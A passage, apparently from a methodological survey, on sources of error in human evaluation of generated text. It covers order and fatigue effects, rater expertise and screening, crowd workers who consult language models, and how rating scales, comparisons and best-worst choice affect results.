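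A coverage score also depends on the quality of its reference. When Liu and colleagues compared four language models, raters who had read the article gave GPT-3 the highest scores on a 1-to-5 scale, but GPT-3 had the lowest fact score. The same raters scored the reference summaries below those of all four models. Length and personal taste may have inflated GPT-3's ratings, but its summaries may also have included important points that the references lacked.

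Finally, the splitting itself can go wrong. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) compares units written by people, by a language model and by programs that parse sentences. Raters judged whether the units were well formed and free of invented content. They scored the human and model units about equally high and the parsed ones lower. Yet for shorter texts, the human units gave substantially better results when used to evaluate individual summaries, so they had an advantage the raters hadn't noticed. Researchers who generate units automatically should check a sample against the original text before raters see them.

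### Order and context

The same item can get a different score depending on what the rater has just read. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The opposite, in which a score moves towards the previous one, is called assimilation.

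An item's position in the sequence also affects its score. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. Their own experiments with crowdworkers on a simple scoring task also suggested that scores depend on position. They argue that people are cautious at first because they don't yet know how good or bad the other items are. Such caution could keep early scores near the middle of the scale. Showing raters a few varied practice items first should reduce this caution.

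The order of questions about a single item can also change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets for both hate speech and offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they called 41.3% of tweets hateful and 40.0% offensive. In one of the versions that separated the questions, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect with generated text. When raters had just checked a response for a list of specific errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of raters who had not seen the list. Checking for errors first therefore changes what "overall quality" measures, which may be useful if the researcher intends it.

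Anchoring is excessive reliance on the first piece of information a person receives. If one system's output always appears first, the rater's impression of it can affect the rest of the comparison. A rater who sees only one text may also score it too high because they don't think of better alternatives, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback. A reference text supplies an alternative but can become an anchor itself. In *AbGen* (2025), experts therefore scored a model's proposals for scientific experiments before seeing the reference, then could revise their scores. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.71 to 0.78, but the study had no group that saw the reference first, so it can't show how much bias this order prevented. The experts' first scores could also have anchored their revised ones.

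### Fatigue and interfaces

Raters can change their standards over a long job as they tire or gain experience. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether examples of a stylistic habit in research papers were annoying. One of them found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which fits a change between sessions better than gradual tiredness. Bologna and colleagues planned for such changes by shuffling questions within and across batches. They kept all three answers to a question in the same batch so that physicians didn't have to keep switching topics.

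The rating interface can also cause errors. Calò, Penkert and Mahamood (2025), in *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces*, had three usability experts inspect four interfaces from published evaluations. The experts found a slider with a questionable default value, required fields that weren't marked as required, and instructions that raters couldn't return to. A default in the middle of a scale could bias every rater's scores towards the middle. The experts often disagreed with one another (alpha was 0.34), and nobody collected ratings with a repaired interface, so the effect of these flaws on the original results is unknown.

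Aids for raters also need testing, even when they seem helpful. Krishna and colleagues highlighted the source passages most relevant to each clause of a summary, to try to save raters from searching for them. Raters spotted planted errors with 92% accuracy when a program chose the highlights and 93% without highlights. Highlights cut the time for each of the first five clauses from 116 seconds to 85. After that, raters already knew the source, and over the whole summary they were slightly slower with highlights, at 48 seconds a clause against 41 without. Most of the raters interviewed said they still had to read the whole source.

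### What random order can and can't fix

If tired raters score everything 0.5 lower in the second half of a session, showing them 100 of system A's outputs and then 100 of system B's would give A a false lead of 0.5. If the outputs were shown in random order, chance imbalance would typically shift the gap between the systems by only about 0.04, and by less with more items. Both averages would still be about 0.25 lower than if the raters were fresh.

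Each rater should see the summaries in a separate random order. If all raters share one order, they all read the same average summary just after the same weak one and score it too high, so their agreement hides the error. With separate orders, the error varies between raters and averaging their scores reduces it. Because the error now shows up as disagreement, measured agreement may fall even though the design is better.

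| Source of error | Effect of a separate random order for each rater |
|---|---|
| Fatigue or changing standards | Becomes noise in comparisons, but absolute scores stay shifted |
| Contrast with the previous item | Becomes noise |
| Cautious early scores | Mostly becomes noise, but differences between systems look slightly smaller |
| Anchoring on the output shown first | Becomes noise if the order within each comparison is also random |
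| Order of questions about an item | No change |
| Recognizing a system by its style | No change |
| Confident wording, fluency or length | No change |
| Misleading defaults and other interface faults | No change |

Researchers could also shuffle the questions, but the average would then mix answers given under different conditions. It is usually simpler to keep one question order for all systems and report it.

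Raters can sometimes identify a system even when its name is hidden. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) shuffled the columns of translations, but raters reported sometimes recognizing a source by its consistent choices, such as never adapting foreign names. A rater who has formed an opinion of that source can then apply that opinion to its translations in any column.

Random order also works less well if tiredness affects the ratings of some systems more than others. Tired raters may check fewer facts and rely more on tone, which would favour the system that sounds most confident. Shuffling would spread that advantage across the session without removing it. Shorter sessions would help more, as would asking raters for a yes or no on a few randomly chosen facts from each output.

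## Rater qualification, training and attention

Shorter sessions and smaller questions help only those raters who would recognise an error if they looked for it. Someone with no medical training can read every sentence of a health answer carefully and still accept a wrong dose. Researchers often use the label "low-quality rater" both for this person and for someone who clicks through the task without reading, although the two make different errors and need different remedies.

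### Four ways in which raters differ

| What differs | Typical error | What more raters of the same kind would do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Raters miss errors that only a specialist would notice | Nothing, because they miss the same errors |
| Training on the guideline | Raters apply private rules to boundary cases | Bring the average closer to the pool's usual mix of rules |
| Attention | Raters answer carelessly or judge by tone and length | Reduce the noise, but leave gaps between systems too small |
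| Background and values | Raters weigh real features of a text differently | Bring the average closer to the view of whoever is in the pool |

Raters can be strong in one area and weak in another. For example, a cardiologist may know the subject but ignore the guideline. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore coded screening, training, language proficiency and expertise separately when they recorded how studies described their raters.

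Carelessness looks like pure random error, but it also has a systematic effect. Suppose a share *c* of the ratings comes from people who don't read the texts and whose scores average the same for every system. Then:

observed gap between systems = (1 − c) × true gap

If system A should score 4.0 and system B 3.0, but 40% of the ratings are careless, the expected gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6. The better system still scores higher on average, but a small study is more likely to miss the difference.

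### Crowd workers against experts

Three 2021 studies compared pools of raters directly. The systems they tested are long out of date, but the differences between the pools are still useful.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers' and English teachers' ratings of 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model that often strayed from its prompt. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and three teachers scored each story from 1 to 5. The workers lived in English-speaking countries and had good records on the site. A new group of workers rated the human stories on each of three days.

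| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind of story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw only one kind of story at a time scored GPT-2's stories almost as highly as human-written ones, but teachers, who rated the two sets a week apart, saw a clear difference.

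Expertise explains only part of this. Showing crowd workers both stories together restored roughly two-thirds of the difference that the teachers saw. Many of the workers could therefore tell good stories from bad ones but had lacked anything to compare them with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their standards, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. Inattention mattered too. Across the experiments, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. Removing these workers from one day's data raised the average coherence score for human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The teachers cost $187.50 for 200 stories, not much more than the $144 for the crowd.

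The difference in raters' knowledge is easier to see in translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same ten sets of translations, some human and some machine, on the same 0-to-6 scale. For English to German, the two groups ranked the sets in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94, calculated from the published scores). For Chinese to English, the correlation was only about 0.3. The professionals ranked the two human translations highest, while the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh.

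The crowd's Chinese-English scores all fell within 0.28 points of each other, and each sentence had one crowd rating but three professional ones, so noise probably affected some of the ranking. The disagreement over one German translation, which a linguist had paraphrased as freely as possible, looks more systematic. The professionals ranked it above every machine system, while the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues take this as a sign that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The official WMT scores disagreed even more with scores from a scheme in which professionals marked individual errors, but there the method differed as well as the raters.

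Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, examined the effects of expertise and supervision separately. Two linguistics students, serving as experts, rated 50 German summaries on nine criteria. Crowd workers who had passed a screening test did the same task online, and volunteers did it in a supervised laboratory, with 24 crowd workers and 24 volunteers rating each summary. The average ratings from the crowd and the laboratory correlated very strongly on eight of the nine criteria, and both correlated less well with the experts' ratings. Supervision therefore seems to have mattered less than expertise, at least for screened crowd workers.

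The experts were not a reliable standard at first, either. Their kappa was between −0.04 and 0.38, depending on the criterion, before they discussed their ratings, and between 0.47 and 0.82 afterwards. Some of that improvement may come from understanding the criteria better, and some from two people settling on a convenient rule. Iskender and colleagues also point out that experts are not always the right raters, because ordinary readers should judge tools meant for them.

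In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from published studies. They consistently agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with one another.

### Can a few minutes of training replace experience?

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. Unlike rating quality, this task has a known answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Untrained workers were right 58% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

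Another 1,170 people then received one of three short trainings before judging the GPT-3 texts:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three pairs of human and machine texts with explanations | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and the difference was not significant for any single kind of text. They did shift raters' attention to content, as the share of reasons that concerned the content of a text doubled from 25% to 50%, while fewer concerned spelling, grammar and style.

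Raters with long experience of language models did much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave a similar task to nine freelancers, using articles from newer models. Four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mislabelled about half of the human-written ones. Five who often wrote with such models identified 93% and mislabelled about 4%, without training or feedback from the researchers. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had disguised.

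Five people are a small sample, and expertise can go out of date. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles from the first models, but only 17% from a newer one and none after the researchers disguised that model's writing. This person relied on signs of informality. The other four made up for these misses, but a study with a single expert would have had no one to correct them.

### How far experts agree

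Experts still often disagree in recent evaluations. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice from language models, physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where each case pairs one answer with one criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa a little under 0.4.

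Stricter selection of physicians would barely help. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. What the physicians were given to judge made more difference:

| Type of health question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

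In these data, doctors did not disagree most where medicine itself is uncertain. They may share a view of how an answer should handle real uncertainty but fill in missing facts differently. These categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell stable differences of opinion from momentary ones.

Professionals in other fields disagree at a similar rate. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience in one of 44 occupations. Recruits had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Professionals compared pieces of work from their own field, such as reports and spreadsheets, without being told who had made them. They spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. This is equivalent to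 a kappa of 0.42 if each side wins about half the comparisons and there are no ties.

Expertise seems to help most where a criterion has a checkable answer. The English teachers' alpha was 0.54 for whether GPT-2's stories were relevant to the prompt but about zero for how likable the stories were, which no qualification in English would change.

In a study of simplified sentences by Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, three language-processing experts reached an intraclass correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.05 to 0.23 for the raters behind two older datasets. But the experts also had a clearer guideline and rated newer sentences, from models of very different sizes. A wide range of quality raises this coefficient by itself, so expertise may explain only part of the difference.

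When experts continue to disagree, researchers can use that disagreement in their evaluation. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, separates cases on which physicians agree from those on which they don't. Researchers can then score models on accuracy for the first group and on how closely they match the physicians' spread of opinion for the second.

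### Exams, hidden gold items and attention checks

Many researchers screen raters by a crowdsourcing site's own records, such as the share of a worker's past tasks that clients approved. These records do little to distinguish workers, because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers on Mechanical Turk have an approval rate of at least 98%. In their own tests, most stricter requirements hardly changed the ratings.

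An exam set is more informative. Applicants judge items with known answers and need a minimum score to join the study. The usual weakness is length. Suppose the pass mark is 80% on ten items, and an applicant has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The chance of passing is the chance of exactly 8, 9 or 10 correct answers:

45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.233 + 0.121 + 0.028 = 0.38

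So 38% of these applicants get in, although their real accuracy is below the pass mark. A longer exam with the same pass mark separates people better:

| Applicant's real accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 80% | 68% | 59% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

If half the applicants are 70% accurate and half are 90% accurate, 29% of those who pass the ten-item exam will be from the less accurate group. Allowing a second attempt with new items raises the chance that an applicant from that group passes to 62%.

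The choice of items matters as much as their number. Iskender and colleagues had applicants score four summaries, two very good and two very bad, on a five-point scale. An exact match earned four points, each step away cost one, and the pass mark was 10 points out of 16. Of 150 applicants, 98 passed. Someone choosing at random would pass 30% of the time. A person who scored every good summary one step too low would pass easily, and nobody had to judge a mediocre summary, where raters have most room to disagree. (Applicants also had to pass a language test, which would have stopped some of the guessers.)

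Exams measure what raters can do when they know they are being tested. Researchers check how raters perform on the job by mixing gold items, which have known answers, with the real ones. *COMPASS* (2022) cites an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which crowd workers answered 11 questions about stories and did little better than guessing on the one that was a hidden gold item.

An attention check might tell the rater to choose a particular answer, so it tests only whether they are reading. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) included a check in every task and discarded the responses of anyone who failed it. A single check is weak evidence about a rater. Someone who skims a random 30% of items will pass one check at least 70% of the time but, if skimming always means failing, will pass five in a row only about 17% of the time.

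Working time is a useful extra signal of attention if researchers measure it properly. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but this worker had opened several tasks at once. The gaps between submissions showed that the real average was 22 seconds.

Screening raters after the work is done can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowd workers after paying them all. This raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for answers from local students. Researchers should set exclusion rules before they see any ratings.

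### Do gold items select people who think like the designer?

The "known" answer to a gold item is someone's judgment. Suppose a qualification exam has ten gold items, three of them debatable, and a pass mark of 80%. A careful applicant who gets the seven clear items right but disagrees with the designer on the other three scores 70% and fails every time. A less careful applicant, with an 85% chance of matching the designer on any item, passes 82% of the time. The raters who pass will agree well with each other, partly because the exam removed the people who would have disagreed.

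Qualification tests are sometimes meant to exclude raters who disagree with the guideline. If the guideline says that added information counts as unsupported even when it is true, a rater who won't apply that rule is giving the wrong answer, however reasonable their reason. But for open criteria such as helpfulness or offensiveness, excluding dissenters changes the opinion that the study set out to measure.

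*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions for raters from items with very high agreement in an earlier round. Such questions can expose people who haven't understood the task, but they are usually easy, so they are a weak test of whether a rater can find a well-hidden error.

Planted errors make better gold items. If a researcher changes a date in a correct summary, the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's views, and the change can be as subtle as the study requires. If many raters who score well elsewhere fail the same gold item, the answer key is probably wrong or the item is debatable. Statistical models can also estimate a rater's accuracy without gold items, by comparing the rater's answers on ordinary items with everyone else's.

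### Raters who ask a language model

A newer problem is that raters can use a language model to pass the exam and do the job. The available estimates come from writing tasks rather than rating tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers used a model for writing tasks, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific admitted using one for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, which ran until March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience had noticed such use, though others probably missed it. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it.

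Nobody has a comparable figure for ratings, where detection would be harder. The signs that researchers in the survey mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and a score of 4 out of 5 has no writing style to check. Asking for written reasons gives researchers something to inspect, but a model can write those too. Disabling copy and paste reduces the use of models but doesn't end it, and a warning may give some workers the idea of using one.

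Using a model could make an individual rater more accurate. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the models agreed with the human coders better than the crowd workers did. But the ratings would no longer be independent, because raters who consult the same model will tend to miss the same errors, whereas inattentive raters miss different ones.

Suppose 10% of a system's summaries contain a subtle error, and raters working without a model catch 80% of these errors. They report an error rate of 8%. If a third of the raters instead rely on a model that always misses this kind of error, the reported rate falls to 5.3%. The raters who used the model will agree with one another perfectly, so a check on agreement may flag the raters who did the work themselves.

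### Background and values

Raters would still disagree to some extent even if they were all knowledgeable, trained, attentive and working alone. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, shows this for chatbot safety. Dozens of raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups judged each of 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. Some raters lived in the United States and others in India.

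*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan et al., 2023) analysed the judgements of 252 raters. Ethnicity, gender and age all affected whether raters considered a conversation safe, often in combination. The interaction between ethnicity and gender was especially strong for South Asian and East Asian women. Every ethnic group was more concerned about more harmful conversations, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to the degree of harm. A study that balanced men and women but ignored ethnicity would therefore have missed part of this pattern.

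Effects like these make a safety score depend on which raters sign up. If one group flags 30% of a chatbot's replies as unsafe and another flags 20%, the overall rate is 25% when the groups are equal in size and 22% when the second group makes up 80% of the pool. Researchers studying public opinion can set the proportions in advance, or weight the groups afterwards, and publish the result for each group. When raters apply a written policy, a consistent gap between groups is a reason to check whether its wording can be interpreted in different ways.

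A rater's background can also be a poor proxy for the skill a researcher needs. Karpinska and colleagues found that workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the human-written stories 3.45 for coherence on average, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 from workers in English-speaking countries. They recommend restricting such tasks by country, but note that some workers disguise their location. A language test would measure the skill directly and let researchers include fluent readers from any country.

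## Rating scales, comparisons and error marking

A fluent, attentive rater who understands the guideline still has to turn an opinion into an answer that researchers can count. Studies of generated text mostly use seven formats, and each invites its own systematic error:

| Format | What the rater does | How a score results | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert agreement item | Says how far they agree with a statement, such as "The summary is easy to follow" | Researchers number the options and average them | Some people tend to agree with any statement |
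| Numbered scale | Picks a grade, such as 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) | Average grade | Raters avoid the ends or crowd into one part of the scale |
| Slider | Moves a pointer along a line from worst to best | Average position, from 0 to 100 | Raters use different stretches of the line |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two texts | Share of comparisons won | Raters favour one side of the screen or break ties on trivial grounds |
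| Ranking | Puts several texts in order | Average rank | A tiny difference counts as much as a huge one |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of about four texts | Share of times best minus share of times worst | A text scores higher in weak company |
| Error marking | Highlights each error and grades its severity | Weighted count of errors | Missed errors make a text look better |

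Many papers call any numbered scale a Likert scale, although strictly the term covers only sets of agreement items.

### How people use a scale

A severe rater lowers every score by a similar amount, but other habits change how far apart the scores are. *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) describes end-aversion, in which raters avoid the extremes, and positive skew, in which they give too many good scores. A rater who squeezes a scale of 1 to 5 into 2 to 4 halves every gap between systems. Balancing the workload cancels the effect of severity but does not restore these gaps.

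Rating scales also hide differences when most scores fall in the upper part of the scale, because responses of different quality can easily get the same score. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated a small language model's responses from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the responses scored above 4.

When raters are asked how much they agree with a statement, their answers are biased by acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says. Researchers can cancel this bias by pairing each statement with its opposite. Suppose a summary deserves 3.5 out of 5 for readability, and a rater's agreement is always half a point too high. The rater gives 4.0 instead of 3.5 to "easy to follow" and 3.0 instead of 2.5 to "hard to follow". Reversing the second answer (6 − 3.0 = 3.0) and averaging it with the first gives the correct score of 3.5.

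Rating scales also cause problems when the guideline describes only 1 and 5, because each rater then decides what a 3 means. Better labels seem to help. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement rose when WMT's organisers gave their translation scale fuller descriptions.

### When an average puts the worse system first

The points on a rating scale are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal. A rater may see a large difference between a useless summary (1) and a poor but usable one (2), but hardly any between a good one (4) and an excellent one (5). Averaging the scores treats both steps as the same size.

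Suppose the middle column below gives the real value of each score to a reader, and two systems write 100 summaries each:

| Score | Value to the reader | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| **Average score** | | **3.0** | **3.2** |
| **Average value** | | **69.0** | **60.5** |

System B has the higher average score, but A's summaries are worth more to the reader.

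Nobody can observe the values in the middle column, but researchers can check whether they affect the order of the systems by counting how many summaries score at or above each point. A has more summaries at 2 or above (100 against 70) and at 3 or above (80 against 60), while B has more at 4 or above (50 against 20) and at 5 (40 against none). Because neither system leads at every point, their order depends on the size of the steps between points. A system that led at every point would have the higher average under any spacing.

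Few researchers worry about whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. Sönning (2024), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, describes a review of 4,441 linguistics publications. The vast majority of researchers turned graded answers into numbers, and almost all of them spaced the numbers equally.

### Ordinal models

An ordinal model drops the assumption of equal steps. It supposes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and have borders at which one score gives way to the next. The probability of score *k* is:

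P(score = k) = Φ(τₖ − μ) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − μ)

Here μ is the system's average quality, τₖ is the border above score *k*, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The data determine the borders, which can be any distance apart. If a 4 covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5, a system with an average quality of 0 gets a 4 in 24% of cases, and one with an average of 0.5 gets it in 34%.

In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) measured how much statistical power researchers lose by treating ratings as ordinary numbers. They fitted ordinal models to six sets of real ratings and used the results to simulate studies comparing two systems. They varied the number of items, the number of ratings per item, the noise and the true difference between the systems, and simulated 100 studies for each combination. They then analysed each study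 with an ordinal model and with a conventional model that treats ratings as ordinary numbers. The ordinal model was more likely to detect the difference in every condition, and with 50 items it did about as well as the conventional model with 100.

The simulated scores came from an ordinal model, which favoured the ordinal analysis, so the saving in a real study depends on how closely real raters match the model. Howcroft and Rieser tested whether researchers would miss a real difference, but not whether they would get its direction wrong. Their model assumes that quality varies equally within each system, which is false for systems A and B above. It also gives all raters the same borders between scores, although some Rasch models estimate separate ones. If researchers publish how many times each system received each score, readers can check the result under other assumptions.

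### What an average assumes about raters

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) treats a rating as an estimate of how much a text is worth to the rater, and identifies several problems, including unequal steps. Even with equal steps, rounding can reverse a result. Suppose a rater rounds every value up to the next whole number. All of system A's texts are worth 2.9 and score 3. Half of system B's texts are worth 2.1 and score 3, and half are worth 3.1 and score 4. A's texts are worth more on average (2.9 against 2.6), but B's get the higher average score (3.5 against 3.0).

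Rounding can reverse the order of two systems' average ratings only if the true gap between them is under one point, which is common when a new system slightly improves on an old one. The two systems' texts must also differ in where their quality falls between points on the scale. If both systems' texts are spread fairly evenly between points, rounding shifts both averages by about the same amount.

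Averaging also assumes that people prefer the system whose output is more valuable on average, but they may not if that system's rare failures are bad enough. For example, a company might reject a chatbot that gives excellent answers but occasionally insults customers.

Averaging scores across raters also assumes that they use the numbers in the same way. Suppose one rater uses the whole slider and scores A 40 points above B. Three others use only the top of the slider and score B 5 points above A. The average gap is (40 − 5 − 5 − 5) / 4, or about 6 points in A's favour, although three of the four raters prefer B. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest fixing the ends of the scale by showing all raters the same examples of a perfect and a failed output. This is feasible for translation but not for stories, which can be excellent in too many different ways.

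For open-ended writing, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters to compare the systems directly. A rater reads several outputs from each system and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one writes better than the other. They tested this method with 90 crowd workers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected five results: each model should beat the next smaller one, people should beat the smallest model, and people should tie with the largest. The method produced all five results, while five-point ratings produced two.

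The test is less decisive than it sounds. For the two larger pairs of models, the ratings differed in the expected direction, by 0.32 and 0.24 points, but not significantly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out a lack of data because they calculate that their tests would almost always detect differences of the observed size. If so, these two differences should have been significant. The expected tie is also doubtful, because it is based on Clark and colleagues' finding that people couldn't tell GPT-3's texts from human ones, and people can prefer one kind of text without knowing who wrote it.

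### Do comparisons work better than ratings?

Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments, each with one set of texts. Some raters scored single texts, while others saw two texts side by side and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The table gives the number of significant differences between systems and Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far raters put things in the same order:

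| Texts and criterion | Differences found by ratings | By comparisons | W, ratings | W, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people, clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| References to people, fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts, clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weather forecasts, readability | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
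| Image descriptions, clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Image descriptions, fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Comparisons improved agreement on clarity every time but made almost no difference for fluency. The comparison studies found more significant differences partly because they used more trials, 2.5 times as many for the forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the image descriptions. The number of trials was equal only for the references to people, where comparisons did better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency.

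In the image study, the raters who scored single descriptions used an unmarked slider, and differences between raters explained more of the variation in scores than differences between systems. Belz and Kow concluded that the benefit came from comparing texts rather than from using a continuous scale.

Their next study, *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011), supports this. People rated the forecasts and image descriptions on either a seven-point scale or a slider, and the choice hardly affected the results. The systems' average scores on the two scales correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. Over both criteria and both kinds of text, the slider revealed 73 significant differences out of a possible 166, and the seven-point scale revealed 69. Raters strongly preferred the slider, which spares them from choosing between a 4 and a 5 when they mean something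 in between, and that is a fair reason to use one.

Novikova and colleagues (2018), in *RankME*, combined comparison with a scale that has no upper limit. In magnitude estimation, the rater sees a reference text with a fixed score, such as 100, and gives 200 to a text that is twice as good. RankME has raters do this for several systems' outputs at once. Novikova and colleagues tested it on 100 outputs from each of three systems, with three crowd workers per output, and measured agreement by the intraclass correlation:

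| Criterion | Six-point scale, questions together | Six-point scale, questions separate | RankME, questions together | RankME, questions separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

RankME worked best when workers rated each criterion in a separate task. When they answered all the questions together, they agreed on naturalness and quality almost as poorly as they did with the six-point scale. Separating the questions also reduced the halo effect. On the six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality fell from 0.54 to about zero. However, workers who rated naturalness separately did not see the input data, so separating the questions was not the only change. The six-point scale was good enough for informativeness, which raters can check against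 the input.

RankME can also be used to compare many systems. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the organisers of a competition in generating text from data used it to rank 21 systems, showing workers five outputs at a time and allowing ties.

### Best-worst choice

Comparing every pair soon requires many judgments, because *k* systems make k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 11 systems make 55. Best-worst choice yields more comparisons per answer. If a rater picks A as the best of four texts and D as the worst, A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, all but B against C.

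Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method by having crowd workers judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Each term appeared in eight groups of four, and ten people chose the most and least positive terms in each group, giving 80 judgements per term. A term chosen as most positive 30 times and least positive 10 times would score (30 − 10) / 80 = 0.25. Other workers rated the terms on a nine-point scale.

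To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the answers in half and correlated the two resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for the scale. The advantage of best-worst choice was largest for difficult phrases. For positive phrases with a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choice and 0.17 for the scale.

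Best-worst choice needed three judgements per term to reach 0.95, while the rating scale needed ten. But each best-worst judgement covers four terms, so three judgements per term require reading 12 terms, compared with ten for the scale. The extra reading hardly matters with single words. With 200-word summaries, reading takes most of the time, so best-worst choice might save no time unless raters remember summaries they have already read.

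### When ratings and choices contradict each other

A person who rates one response 6 and another 5 should prefer the first when comparing them directly. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of responses by collecting ratings of single responses and, independently, direct choices between the responses in each pair, with "equal" as an option. The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs.

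That figure sounds like widespread contradiction, but in most of these cases one format produced a tie:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
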